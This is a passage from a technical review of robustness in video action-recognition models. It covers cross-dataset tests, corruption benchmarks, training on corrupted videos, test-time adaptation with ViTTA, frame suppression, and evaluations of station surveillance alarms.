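Here n is the number of clips, m is the average number per video, and r is the correlation between a model's results on two clips from the same video. The 4,708 clips are equivalent to 4,708 separate videos if r is 0, but to only 536 if r is 1. Nobody has published r for UCF101-DS, but if it were 0.3, the clips would be equivalent to about 1,400 separate videos. For an accuracy near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error would then be about 2.6 points, compared with 1.4 if r were 0 and 4.2 if r were 1. Videos that provide far more clips than average make the margin wider.

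If the haircut video was under 60 seconds long, as the selection rule requires, its 76 clips must either overlap or last less than 0.8 seconds on average. Overlapping clips repeat some of the same footage, while very short clips may miss the action and are much shorter than the UCF101 training videos, which last about 7 seconds. The video might also have been longer than the rule allows. In any of these cases, averaging the results within each source video first would be better, because one haircut video would then not count as much as dozens of other videos.

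The high-jump results also make it harder to generalise about architectures. ResNet50 and R3D are both convolutional, but their results differ by seven clips, while those of ResNet50 and MViT, a transformer, differ by five. One video is not enough to rank the networks, and comparing one transformer with one convolutional network doesn't show how the two kinds differ in general.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

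Kim and colleagues used a second dataset as the test instead of searching for new videos. They matched 28 HMDB51 classes and 65 UCF101 classes with equivalent classes in Kinetics-400, trained models on the HMDB51 or UCF101 videos, and tested them on the Kinetics videos without further training. The models started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs, so none had been trained on Kinetics. This makes the test stricter than UCF101-DS, where Kinetics pretraining may have helped the models.

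The table shows models trained without altered copies of the training videos. UniFormer-S, like Swin-T, is a small transformer. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training data and model | Same dataset | Kinetics | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, 65 classes: TSM | 77.5% | 39.1% | .50 |
| UCF101, 65 classes: UniFormer-S | 52.1% | 18.8% | .36 |
| HMDB51, 28 classes: TSM | 55.5% | 29.8% | .54 |
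| HMDB51, 28 classes: Swin-T | 54.7% | 25.3% | .46 |
| HMDB51, 28 classes: UniFormer-S | 29.4% | 14.5% | .49 |

TSM loses about half its accuracy when the videos come from a different dataset, while the seven convolutional networks in the 2021 corruption study kept 76 to 82 per cent of their accuracy on Mini Kinetics-C. The comparison is rough because the classes and training data differ, but it suggests that changing the source of the videos can reduce accuracy more than a typical artificial corruption does. The proposed remedy, training on videos deliberately altered to be difficult, recovers only a few points.

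However, part of the loss may come from the labels. To match the datasets, Kim and colleagues combined classes that looked similar and had related names, then checked the matches by hand. In the Kinetics test, UCF101's "BreastStroke" also includes backstroke, and "Haircut" includes shaving a head and braiding hair. HMDB51's "dive" includes bungee jumping. A model that has only seen people dive into water could not have learned that a bungee jump counts as diving, so its error there results from the matching and is weak evidence of how it handles a shaky camera.

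Separate results for exact matches would help. "Playing piano" is nearly the same class in both datasets, apart from some Kinetics videos of organs, so a large drop there would be better evidence that the footage was the problem. Kim and colleagues do report that sit-ups, shooting a bow and drinking were among the HMDB51 classes with the largest losses. They attribute the general drop to greater camera movement in Kinetics and more varied object sizes in the frame, but don't measure how much each contributes.

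Their results also conflict with the 2023 finding that transformers are more robust. TSM beats Swin-T on Kinetics by 4.5 points after training on HMDB51 and by 2.1 points after training on UCF101. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the shifts are natural and because transformers need more training data than these small datasets provide. The second explanation is more convincing for UniFormer-S, which reaches only 29.4 per cent on HMDB51 and evidently hasn't learned the task well, than for Swin-T trained on HMDB51. That model scores within a point of TSM on HMDB51 but falls further behind on Kinetics.

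### Comparing features when the classes differ

Matching classes takes manual work, so Kim and colleagues also tested models on datasets with different classes. They removed the trained model's classifier and kept the part that turns a video x into a list of features h(x). For each class k in the new dataset, they averaged the features of its training videos to get a class prototype c_k. They then gave each test video the label of the prototype with the highest cosine similarity:

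cos(h(x), c_k) = h(x) · c_k / (|h(x)| |c_k|)

Suppose the prototype for "drink" is (3, 1) and the prototype for "eat" is (1, 3). A test video with features (4, 2) has a similarity of .99 to "drink" and .71 to "eat", so it gets the label "drink". (The published formula for turning similarities into probabilities has a minus sign that would favour the least similar class. The reported accuracies are far too high for that, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

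TSM reached 60.5 per cent on the 101 classes of UCF101 after training on HMDB51, and 37.6 per cent on the 51 classes of HMDB51 after training on UCF101. UCF101 is an easier test because many of its clips come from the same recordings, so the two scores can't show which training set produces more robust features.

It is also easier to score well with this method than with the first, because the prototypes come from labelled videos in the new dataset. If every new video is dark, the prototypes are built from dark videos too, and the model may score well even though its original classifier would have failed. This is a reasonable test for a developer who can collect some labelled footage at a new site. For a model that has to work there immediately, the matched-class test is closer to real use.

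The prototype test also lacks an important baseline. All the models started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet features alone might be enough to identify many UCF101 classes from an object such as a horse or a piano. Testing the same networks before video training would show how much that training contributed.

### Separating viewpoint, place and performer

A drop in performance between two datasets can reflect many differences at once, so other researchers have tested particular kinds of shift separately. Sarkar, Beirami and Etemad (2023), in *Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts*, compared six methods of pretraining on videos without labels. Five of them learn to match views of the same video, rather than videos with captions. Of these, v-SimCLR and v-MoCo are contrastive, so they also push different videos apart, while v-BYOL, v-SimSiam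 and v-DINO do not. The sixth, v-MAE, reconstructs hidden pixels, as VideoMAEv2 does.

The study covers four shifts in which the actions stay the same:

- A context shift changes the surroundings, such as moving a familiar action to an unusual place.
- A viewpoint shift changes the position of the camera.
- An actor shift changes who performs the action.
- A source shift changes the dataset the videos come from, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues.

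Distribution shift also includes actions that were missing from the training data. In zero-shot recognition, the model has to name a new action without labelled examples of it. In open-set recognition, it has to detect when a video shows none of the actions it was trained to recognize. Sarkar (2025), in *Multimodal Learning from Videos*, argues that researchers need to know how these methods fail under such shifts before anyone can rely on them in practice.

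Including several methods makes this design more informative than a comparison of two networks. For example, if contrastive pretraining made models more sensitive to viewpoint, both contrastive methods should show it. The shifts are still only partly separate. A head-mounted camera changes the viewpoint, but it also shakes more and shows hands instead of whole bodies, so any of these could cause a drop in accuracy.

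*A Large-scale Study of Spatiotemporal Representation Learning* (Deng, 2023) tested six video models with supervised and self-supervised pretraining and found that a change of viewpoint greatly affects accuracy. The artificial camera corruptions in Kinetics400-P barely test this effect, because they rotate or shift a flat picture and the same side of the person stays visible. Moving a real camera from the front of a room to the ceiling hides the face and hands and reveals the top of the head. TimeSformer's high scores under the artificial corruptions therefore can't be used to predict how it would do with a ceiling camera.

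Deng also found that high accuracy on datasets resembling Kinetics-400 does not necessarily carry over to other uses, and that simple 2D video models with strong image backbones can outperform recent transformers. The second finding fits TSM's lead over Swin-T, although it concerns accuracy in general rather than the accuracy lost under a shift. *How Severe is Benchmark-Sensitivity in Video Self-Supervised Learning?* ran more than 500 experiments with nine self-supervised methods, varying the type of footage, the task, the number of training examples and the similarity of the actions. It similarly found that standard benchmarks were a poor guide to performance under these changes.

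A model's rank on Kinetics is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank on footage from a hospital's cameras. A few hundred labelled videos from those cameras would be more useful, provided they cover many different days and people.

### Does robustness to artificial corruptions predict robustness to real shifts?

The largest test of this question used photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Their measure, effective robustness, is

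ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the original test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the accuracy on the new set that one would expect from acc₁. Taori and colleagues estimate β by fitting a line to the results of standard models, after transforming the accuracies so that the relationship is close to straight.

In this invented example, standard models with 70 per cent accuracy on the original test get 50 per cent on the new one, and those with 80 per cent get 62 per cent.

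| | Original test | New test | Expected | Effective robustness | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, standard | 70 | 50 | 50 | 0 | .71 |
| Model B, standard | 80 | 62 | 62 | 0 | .78 |
| Model B after special training | 70 | 56 | 50 | +6 | .80 |

Model B keeps a larger share of its accuracy than model A, but both are exactly as robust as their original accuracy predicts. The ratio that the video studies call relative robustness can therefore rise simply because a model is better at the task. Effective robustness isn't enough on its own either. In the last row, special training raised it by 6 points but lowered accuracy on the new test from 62 to 56, so a user would be better off with the model without that training. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy on the new test "relative robustness", which is different from the video studies' ratio of the same name.

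One test on video frames counts an image classifier as correct only if it recognises the object in a chosen frame and in all its neighbours up to ten frames away. On one dataset used for this test, models trained on adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but their accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the models they were derived from.

Robustness to artificial corruptions only weakly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. The correlation between the two kinds of effective robustness was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. This may be partly because most models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 fell within a range of about 3 points, leaving little variation to predict.

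Corruptions still have some use as a guide to natural shifts. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were more closely related to some natural shifts than the average over all corruptions was. One training method that combines several artificial distortions gained 11.2 points of effective robustness on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. But training on brightness changes or blur did not give substantial effective robustness on the re-collected photographs and similar datasets. Larger and more varied training sets helped most consistently, though the gains were still small and unreliable. In the best case, they reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

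These numbers may not apply to video, because the models classified single images. There is much less evidence for video. MViT beats the convolutional networks under most artificial corruptions on UCF101-P and usually beats ResNet50 on UCF101-DS, so the two kinds of test rank MViT and ResNet50 in the same order. But two tests would agree on the order of two models half the time by chance. He et al. found that the order of two video-language models changed between artificial and real rain, although the scenes and questions changed as well.

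Kim and colleagues' results allow one rough estimate of effective robustness for video. After training on HMDB51, TSM and Swin-T have almost the same accuracy on the original dataset, so any reasonable β would predict almost the same accuracy for both on Kinetics. TSM actually scores 4.5 points higher on Kinetics, so its effective robustness is about 4 points above Swin-T's. Neither model was in the 2021 or 2023 corruption study, so there are no scores on artificial corruptions to compare with this estimate.

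A proper test would run the same large group of video models on both kinds of footage. With only eight models, as in the 2021 study, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Detecting a correlation as weak as the 0.24 found in photographs would take about 67 models. The natural footage should include hundreds of independent recordings for each condition and cover the same actions as the original test. Filming each action simultaneously from the usual position and from the ceiling would pair every unusual video with an ordinary one, so that a drop in accuracy could be traced to the viewpoint.

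## Experiments that try to repair the models: training on corruptions and adapting during use

Developers can try to make a model more robust by adding noise, fog or other corruptions to its training videos. Another method, test-time adaptation, keeps updating the model's weights during use, based on the unlabelled videos it receives. Both approaches have raised accuracy in some experiments. But training on one corruption often lowers accuracy on others, and adaptation works less well when consecutive videos show the same action.

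### Training on Gaussian noise

Adding noise to training photographs usually makes image networks more robust to corruption on average. Yi and colleagues tried this with video by training a 3D ResNet-18 on videos with random noise added to every frame, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2.

| 3D ResNet-18 (per cent) | Mini Kinetics-C: no noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | Mini SSV2-C: no noise | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
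| Clean accuracy | 66.2 | 63.6 | 57.8 | 53.0 | 47.5 | 45.7 |
| Mean corrupted accuracy | 53.3 | 50.1 | 43.8 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 36.2 |
| Shot noise | 47.7 | 61.9 | 60.7 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 46.4 |
| Rain | 45.8 | 50.6 | 46.6 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 36.5 |
| Fog | 40.5 | 28.7 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| Contrast | 43.0 | 28.2 | 16.9 | 42.9 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| Motion blur | 53.4 | 45.4 | 37.2 | 34.9 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
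| Frame-rate conversion | 65.1 | 62.0 | 56.4 | 42.9 | 36.6 | 34.7 |

Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise and rain but lowered it on the other ten corruptions. Fog and contrast account for most of the drop in mean accuracy. When those two are excluded, the network trained on the weaker noise averages 54.4 per cent on Mini Kinetics-C, against 55.6 for the network trained on clean videos. Its relative robustness to the ten corruptions that remain is slightly higher, at 85.5 per cent against 84.0.

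Yi and colleagues report that relative robustness fell in every case, but on Mini SSV2-C that result depends on the misprinted mean of 42.6. With the correct mean of 40.8, the stronger noise raises relative robustness from 76.9 to 79.2 per cent, but only because clean accuracy falls by a larger proportion than corrupted accuracy does. The network trained without noise is still the better choice unless the camera mostly records noisy or rainy scenes.

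The results fit poorly with Yi and colleagues' conjecture that noise drawn separately for each frame obscures real motion by adding false motion. If so, the noise should do the most harm on SSv2, where labels depend more on movement. Clean accuracy falls further on SSv2 with the weaker noise (5.5 points, against 2.6 on Kinetics), but less with the stronger noise (7.3 against 8.4). The largest losses come from fog and reduced contrast, which involve no motion. With the weaker noise, accuracy under frame-rate conversion falls less than a point further than clean accuracy, so the network has hardly become more sensitive to timing.

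The results on fog and low contrast may have a simpler explanation. A network that has learned to ignore small random differences in brightness may also ignore the faint edges still visible in fog. Researchers could test the conjecture by repeating the training with the same noise pattern on every frame of a clip. That noise doesn't flicker, so any remaining harm could not come from false motion.

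### Training on one corruption at a time

Yi and colleagues also trained 12 copies of 3D ResNet-18 on 40 Kinetics classes, each on videos with a single corruption at severity level 3. The third column below compares each copy with the clean-trained network on the corruption used to train that copy.

| Corruption in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on that corruption | Mean corrupted accuracy |
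|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | – | 65.8 |
| Fog | 41.6 | 39.0 → 55.7 | 41.8 |
| Contrast | 49.6 | 54.0 → 67.1 | 47.5 |
| Brightness | 71.2 | 70.0 → 74.3 | 59.8 |
| Motion blur | 71.3 | 71.8 → 75.7 | 60.6 |
| Shot noise | 71.5 | 57.4 → 73.6 | 61.4 |
| Saturation | 75.4 | 66.5 → 68.5 | 61.9 |
| Rain | 73.7 | 70.0 → 74.9 | 63.1 |
| Packet loss | 77.3 | 72.0 → 73.0 | 64.6 |
| Frame-rate conversion | 80.3 | 76.8 → 77.2 | 65.5 |
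| H.265, constant rate factor | 78.8 | 70.4 → 74.4 | 65.8 |
| Bit error | 77.8 | 67.3 → 73.4 | 66.5 |
| H.265, average bit rate | 79.4 | 74.2 → 75.9 | 66.6 |

Every copy improved on the corruption it was trained on, but nine of the 12 ended with a lower mean than the clean-trained network. Training on fog, contrast, brightness, motion blur, shot noise, saturation or rain lowered the mean by 2.7 to 24.0 points. Training on compression, transmission errors or a changed frame rate raised or lowered it by at most 1.2 points. These small changes may be due to chance, because the 40 classes have roughly 2,000 test videos in total, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points.

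The fog-trained network is the worst in the table, although its relative robustness, 100.5 per cent, is the highest. It is more accurate in fog than on clear video. On videos with altered saturation it gets 28.2 per cent right, against 66.5 per cent for the clean-trained network. Yi and colleagues appear to have trained each copy only on corrupted videos, so this one's training set would have contained no clear videos. Including some would probably have prevented part of the loss of accuracy.

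Training on one corruption does not always improve accuracy on a similar-looking one. Fog reduces contrast, but the network trained on the contrast corruption scores 38.9 per cent in fog, almost the same as the 39.0 per cent of the network trained on clean video. Training on bit errors, however, raises accuracy under packet loss to 75.1 per cent, higher than training on packet loss itself does. This may be because both corruptions spread through the frames that the decoder rebuilds. For a camera with an unreliable connection, the gain seems worth losing about one point of accuracy on clean video.

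### Mixtures of corruptions, and tests on natural footage

Schiappa and colleagues drew corruptions at random during training instead of using a single one. They started with ResNet50 and MViT, both pretrained on Kinetics-400, and trained them on four altered versions of UCF101:

- The spatial version used speckle noise, Gaussian noise and rotation.
- The temporal version used jumbling, freezing and changed sampling rates.
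- The mixed version drew from both groups.
- The PixMix version blended each frame with a fractal. PixMix is a method from still images that mixes pictures with abstract patterns, and each frame received a different fractal.

For the spatial, temporal and mixed versions, training used severity levels 1 to 3 and testing used levels 4 and 5. The spatial test used shot noise, impulse noise, translation and a fixed rotation. The temporal test repeated the three training corruptions and added reversal and box jumbling, so it measures robustness to both new corruptions and stronger versions of those used in training.

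On corrupted UCF101 videos, ResNet50 became more robust after spatial and PixMix training but less robust after mixed training. MViT benefited less. Schiappa and colleagues also tested the retrained models on UCF101-DS, their collection of YouTube videos recorded in unusual conditions. The supplement reports these results for four networks as a modified score, 2 minus the ratio of clean-trained to corruption-trained accuracy. A score of 1.16 therefore means that accuracy rose by about 19 per cent, for example from 50 to 59.5 per cent, and a score of 0.08 means that it fell by about half. The table converts all the scores into these relative changes.

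| Change in accuracy on UCF101-DS | Spatial | Temporal | Mixed | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | +19% | +14% | +6% | +12% |
| X3D | +33% | −9% | +14% | −2% |
| R2D1 | −12% | +19% | +2% | −39% |
| MViT | −48% | −44% | −29% | −42% |

Schiappa and colleagues conclude that training on corrupted data benefits convolutional networks more than transformers. ResNet50 gains from all four versions of this training, but X3D and R2D1, which are also convolutional, gain from only some of them. R2D1 loses 39 per cent of its accuracy after PixMix training. PixMix mixes a new fractal into every frame, which produces flicker much as independent noise does. ResNet50 still improved with PixMix, so flicker in training does not harm every network.

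MViT's results look more like a failed training run than a property of transformers. Pretrained MViT keeps 93 per cent of its accuracy on UCF101 videos with disturbed timing, so it barely depends on the order of frames. Training on such videos should therefore change little, yet accuracy on UCF101-DS falls by 44 per cent afterwards. An unsuitable learning rate or too little training could cause a drop this large, and there is no second transformer to compare with.

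Averaging could also exaggerate the loss if Schiappa and colleagues computed the score separately for each category of UCF101-DS, because a very small category could then dominate the result. Suppose MViT got 14 of the 24 "behavioural" clips right after clean training and only one after spatial training. That category would score 2 − 14 = −12. Even if accuracy did not change in the other 14 of the 15 categories that the paper describes, the average would be .13. The accuracies are a better basis for deciding whether to train a transformer this way.

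### Why the two studies disagree

Yi and colleagues found that training on noise lowers robustness, while Schiappa and colleagues found that it can raise robustness. As with model size, Schiappa and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of more and larger datasets. This can't explain the training results, because Schiappa and colleagues trained on UCF101, which has about 9,500 training videos, less than a tenth as many as the Mini Kinetics dataset that Yi and colleagues used.

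The choice of test corruptions probably matters most. Schiappa and colleagues trained on Gaussian and speckle noise, then tested on shot and impulse noise, which look similar to the training noise. They didn't test on fog or contrast, the two corruptions that caused most of the loss in the 2021 noise experiment. If Yi and colleagues had tested only on shot noise, they would have reported an improvement from 47.7 to 61.9 per cent.

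The training sets also differ in variety. A network trained on noise, rotation and several severity levels has less opportunity to specialise than one trained only on fog at level 3. Pretraining may help too, since ResNet50 was trained on ordinary Kinetics videos before any corrupted ones. Training the same network in both ways and testing it on both lists of corruptions would show how much each difference contributes.

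### Training on deliberately difficult views

Kim and colleagues used altered training videos too, but changed only the framing. They shifted a video by up to 28 pixels, rotated it by up to 10 degrees, slanted it slightly or rescaled it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.5. Their method, adversarial augmentation, looks for the settings that the current model finds hardest:

1. It picks a random shift, rotation, slant and scale for a training video.
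2. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts these settings in the direction that increases the model's error.
3. It then fixes the settings and updates the model's weights on both the original video x and the difficult version x*.

The second update reduces

½ CE(x) + ½ CE(x*) − ½ H(x*)

where CE is the usual classification error. H measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes, so the last term discourages overconfident answers on the difficult version. Unlike an attacker's faint pattern, the changes are plainly visible and resemble a tilted or badly aimed camera. A "curriculum" variant begins with unaltered videos and introduces harder versions later.

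The table gives the results of Kim and colleagues' matched-class test on Kinetics, with the training dataset named first in each row.

| Accuracy on Kinetics (per cent) | No alteration | Random | Adversarial | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101: TSM | 39.1 | 40.9 | 42.4 | 42.5 |
| UCF101: Video Swin | 37.1 | 40.8 | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| UCF101: UniFormer | 18.8 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| HMDB51: TSM | 29.8 | 30.1 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
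| HMDB51: Video Swin | 25.3 | 26.6 | 27.3 | 27.6 |
| HMDB51: UniFormer | 14.5 | 14.3 | 15.1 | 15.3 |

The better of the two methods gains 0.7 to 5.2 points over training without alterations, but only 0.9 to 2.7 points over training with random alterations. For Video Swin and UniFormer trained on UCF101, random alterations provide most of the improvement. UniFormer's gain of 0.7 points on HMDB51 is about as large as the variation between training splits, so it may be due to chance.

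Even the clearer gains recover little of the accuracy lost when the dataset changes. After training on UCF101, TSM loses 38.4 points on Kinetics, and the curriculum recovers 3.4 of them. Kim and colleagues report accuracy on the original dataset only for models trained without alterations, so readers can't calculate the effective robustness of the altered training. It may simply have made the models better at recognising actions in general.

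### How ViTTA adapts a model during use

Training on corruptions requires anticipating which ones a camera will meet. *Video Test-Time Adaptation for Action Recognition* (Lin, Mirza and colleagues, 2022) introduced ViTTA, which instead adapts trained models to whatever video they receive during use. It needs no labels and does not change the original training. (The lead author is Wei Lin, not the Ji Lin who led the work on TSM.)

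The idea is that corruption shifts a network's internal features away from the range its classifier learned to interpret. Before use, ViTTA stores the mean and variance of each feature over the training videos, for the last two of the network's four blocks. It then processes one video at a time:

1. It samples two clips from the new video, each with frames spread evenly over its length.
2. It computes the mean and variance of every feature across both clips.
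3. It adds these to running averages, in which the new video has a weight of 0.1.
4. It measures how far the running averages lie from the stored training values.
5. It measures how far the predictions for the two clips lie from their average.
6. It updates all the network's weights once to reduce both differences, and then labels the video.

If m is the feature mean for video i, the running average is

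μ(i) = 0.1 m + 0.9 μ(i − 1)

and the variance v follows the same rule. The update reduces

Σ ( |μ(i) − μ_train| + |v(i) − v_train| ) + 0.1 × disagreement

where the sum covers all the stored features. Suppose a feature averages 2.0 on the training videos but 3.0 on noisy ones. If the running average began at 2.0 and the weights stayed the same, it would reach 2.1 after one noisy video and about 2.65 after ten. The updates counteract this by pushing the feature back towards 2.0.

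The disagreement term compares the final predictions for the two clips. If they give "opening" probabilities of .8 and .6, the average is .7 and each differs from it by .1, so that class adds .2 to the disagreement. In one test, using a second clip with this term raised accuracy from 75.6 to 78.2 per cent. Using more than two clips added almost nothing.

### How much accuracy adaptation recovers

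Lin and colleagues tested ViTTA on 12 corruptions at severity level 5. They used TANet, a 2D network that generates its temporal filters from the video, and a Video Swin Transformer larger than the Swin-T in other studies. In the mixed test, each video randomly received one of the 12 corruptions or none. The fifth column is calculated from the three before it.

| Per cent | Clean | Corrupted | With ViTTA | Share of loss recovered | Mixed | Mixed, with ViTTA |
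|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANet, UCF101 | 96.7 | 51.4 | 78.2 | 59 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| TANet, SSv2 | 60.0 | 24.3 | 38.0 | 38 | 26.9 | 32.9 |
| TANet, Kinetics-400 | 71.6 | 37.2 | 48.7 | 33 | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| Swin, UCF101 | 97.3 | 78.5 | 84.6 | 33 | 79.6 | 83.1 |
| Swin, SSv2 | 66.4 | 42.2 | 48.5 | 26 | 44.3 | 46.3 |
| Swin, Kinetics-400 | 75.3 | 47.2 | 52.1 | 18 | 49.5 | 49.7 |

ViTTA improved accuracy for all six combinations of model and dataset when the corruption stayed the same. Adaptation methods designed for photographs did much worse when given one video at a time. The best of them raised TANet's accuracy by 4 points on UCF101 and by less than half a point on SSv2 and Kinetics. Many of these methods need a batch of videos to estimate feature statistics. With batches of eight, TENT, which adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident, reached 72.9 per cent on UCF101.

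The gains shrink when every video has a different corruption, because the running averages mix features from noisy, blurred, rainy and compressed videos. For the Swin network on Kinetics, the gain falls from 4.9 points to 0.2. A service that receives uploads from many users would therefore benefit less than a single camera with a persistent fault. Keeping separate averages for each source might help.

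Choosing a different network can help as much as adaptation. On UCF101, Swin without ViTTA scores 78.5 per cent on corrupted videos, slightly more than TANet with ViTTA. Unadapted Swin also beats adapted TANet by 4 points on SSv2, but scores 1.5 points lower on Kinetics.

ViTTA's benefit depends largely on the kind of corruption. With batches of eight videos, it raises TANet's accuracy on Kinetics by 19 points under Gaussian noise and 21 under contrast changes, but by only 5 under motion blur and 0.3 under H.265 compression. Contrast changes shift the model's features but leave much of the picture's detail intact, while strong compression discards detail that adjusting feature averages cannot restore. Five of the 12 corruptions are forms of noise, and this raises ViTTA's mean gain.

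The H.265 test also seems harsher than the one in the 2021 benchmark. TANet's accuracy on Kinetics falls by 57.7 points to 13.9 per cent. In the 2021 results for H.265 with an average bit rate, no network lost more than 8.8 points on average over five severity levels, so even if the entire loss had occurred at level 5, it could not have exceeded 44 points. ViTTA's failure here may therefore be only weak evidence of how it handles ordinary compression.

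The 12 corruptions do not include packet loss, frozen frames or reduced frame rates. ViTTA compares means and variances computed over all frames together, so it does not directly measure the order of the frames. How well it would handle timing faults is unknown.

### What adaptation costs

Adapting a model during use takes time and memory. On an Nvidia A6000 graphics card, ViTTA with TANet takes 0.159 seconds per video and uses 6.5 gigabytes of memory. T3A, which replaces only the classifier, takes 0.042 seconds and uses 2.7 gigabytes. One card could in principle process about 44 streams of seven-second videos in real time with ViTTA, or about 167 with T3A. Adapting only the last block with a single clip reduces ViTTA's time to 0.098 seconds and its accuracy on UCF101 from 78.2 to 75.4 per cent, which may be a sensible compromise on small devices.

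Adaptation also takes time. Accuracy improves quickly over the first 1,000 videos and then levels off. A camera that produces a clip every ten seconds would reach 1,000 in under three hours, but one that records only occasional movement could take weeks.

With ViTTA, the model's prediction for one video depends on the videos before it. About 90 per cent of the running average comes from the latest 22 videos, so those need to be representative of what the camera records. Lin and colleagues tested unrepresentative samples by grouping the videos by class. Kinetics has about 50 test videos per class, so 22 consecutive videos often show the same action. ViTTA can then treat the features of that action as corruption and adjust the model to remove them.

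In this test, TANet's accuracy with ViTTA falls from 78.2 to 71.4 per cent on UCF101 and from 38.0 to 31.5 per cent on SSv2. Both are still well above the unadapted scores. But for the Swin network on SSv2, the gain from adaptation shrinks from 6.3 points to 0.8. Other methods reduce accuracy. TENT, for example, lowers TANet's accuracy on Kinetics from 37.2 to 8.8 per cent when it processes one video at a time. A corridor camera that records people walking for most of the day produces a stream much like the one in this test, so testing on videos in random order overstates how well adaptation works in use.

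A sudden return to clean video seems to cause less trouble. Lin and colleagues switched Gaussian noise on and off about every 500 videos, and ViTTA quickly regained its original accuracy on the clean videos. But they plotted accuracy over a moving window of 75 videos, which can make a short drop hard to see. If accuracy fell from 97 to 50 per cent for ten videos after each switch, the plotted accuracy would fall by only about 6 points.

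ViTTA also needs statistics from suitable training videos. TANet's accuracy on corrupted UCF101 videos is 78.2 per cent with statistics from UCF101 itself, 74.5 per cent with statistics from Kinetics, and 65.6 per cent with statistics from SSv2. On Kinetics, using SSv2 statistics raises accuracy by only 1.3 points over no adaptation. A developer who no longer has the training videos can use averages stored inside some networks, but accuracy is then 2 to 5 points lower.

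Because the incoming videos have no labels, an operator can't tell directly whether an update has helped. Occasionally comparing the updated model with the original on a small labelled sample would reveal a decline.

### Giving damaged frames less influence

A model can also respond to faults without changing its weights, by relying less on frames that look damaged. Mohammadi and Rowlands (2026) tested this in *Reliable Egocentric Action Anticipation via Temporal Reliability Suppression and Compositional Graph Decoding*, where a network predicts the next action from ten seconds of first-person video. Anticipating an action is harder than recognizing one already in view, so scores on the two tasks are not comparable.

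The network is a transformer that receives ten sets of features, one for each sampled frame. A small added component gives frame j a suppression score s_j between 0 and 1, where 1 means the frame looks damaged. The transformer subtracts β s_j from every attention score for that frame. The multiplier β starts at 2, which multiplies a fully suppressed frame's attention weight by about 0.14 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The network uses the suppression scores again when it averages the frames for its prediction.

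Mohammadi and Rowlands trained this component on frames they had corrupted themselves, so they knew which ones were damaged. They added a second correction that favours verb-noun pairs that are common in the training labels, which lowers the chance that the model predicts an unlikely pair such as "open knife".

| EGTEA Gaze+ (per cent) | Clean | Blanked frames | Noise | Frozen frames | Mean of six corruptions |
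|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean videos | 33.6 | 9.4 | 23.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| Trained on corruptions | 28.4 | 22.1 | 19.7 | 25.5 | 22.6 |
| With frame suppression | 29.5 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 24.9 |
| With both corrections | 33.0 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 30.4 | 29.1 |

Training on corruptions has the same drawback here as in the 2021 study. It greatly improves accuracy on blanked frames, which made up half of the training corruptions, but lowers it on clean videos, noise and frozen frames. Suppression then adds 2.3 points to the mean. The correction for verbs and nouns adds another 4.2 points, but it isn't specific to corruption. When Mohammadi and Rowlands added it to a network trained with repeated frames, clean accuracy rose from 32.7 to 36.5 per cent.

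They also corrupted the extracted features instead of the video frames. A blanked frame then becomes a row of zeros, which is easy to detect, whereas a smear or a block of damaged pixels would still produce features that look partly normal. Accuracy on real damaged video could therefore be lower.

The main weakness of suppression shows up on frozen frames, where the network is less accurate than the one trained on clean videos, even with both corrections. The added component examines each frame separately, and a repeated frame looks normal on its own. Comparing neighbouring frames would reveal the repetition, but the component would still have to distinguish a stalled stream from a person standing still.

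## Reports from camera systems in service

Reports from cameras in stations and streets cover combinations of faults that benchmarks leave out, such as heavy rain at night on a camera mounted too high. They also show what staff did with the alerts. However, operators seldom film the same scenes with and without a fault, suppliers rarely disclose their networks, and few people count the events that the software missed. A field report can therefore show that a system performed poorly in the rain, but seldom how much the rain reduced its accuracy.

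Two public evaluations give the most detail. France tested video alarms around the 2024 Olympics, and a legally required committee, the Comité d'évaluation, assessed them in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Transport for London (TfL) tried similar alarms at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. Its internal review, *Smart Stations*, is public in redacted form.

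### Which alarms recognise actions

Most of these alarms detect a person or an object and apply a rule, such as "nobody may stand here", without identifying an action. The last column is a judgement based on what each alarm has to detect.

| Alarm | What the software has to find | Bearing on action recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, person on the track | a person inside an area drawn on the picture | weak |
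| Abandoned bag | an object with nobody near it for a set time | weak |
| Overcrowding | the number of people in an area | weak |
| Wrong-way movement, crowd surge | direction or speed over several frames | moderate |
| Arms raised | a pose | moderate |
| Person on the floor | a posture, or the fall before it | moderate to strong |
| Fare evasion | someone jumping over or crawling under a gate | strong |

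Darkness and blur can harm any of these systems, but intrusion alarms also fail in ways that have no equivalent in action recognition. The Comité d'évaluation found false intrusion alerts when the head and chest of someone standing on a platform overlapped the track behind them in the two-dimensional image. The model had detected the person correctly, and the error came from the intrusion zone.

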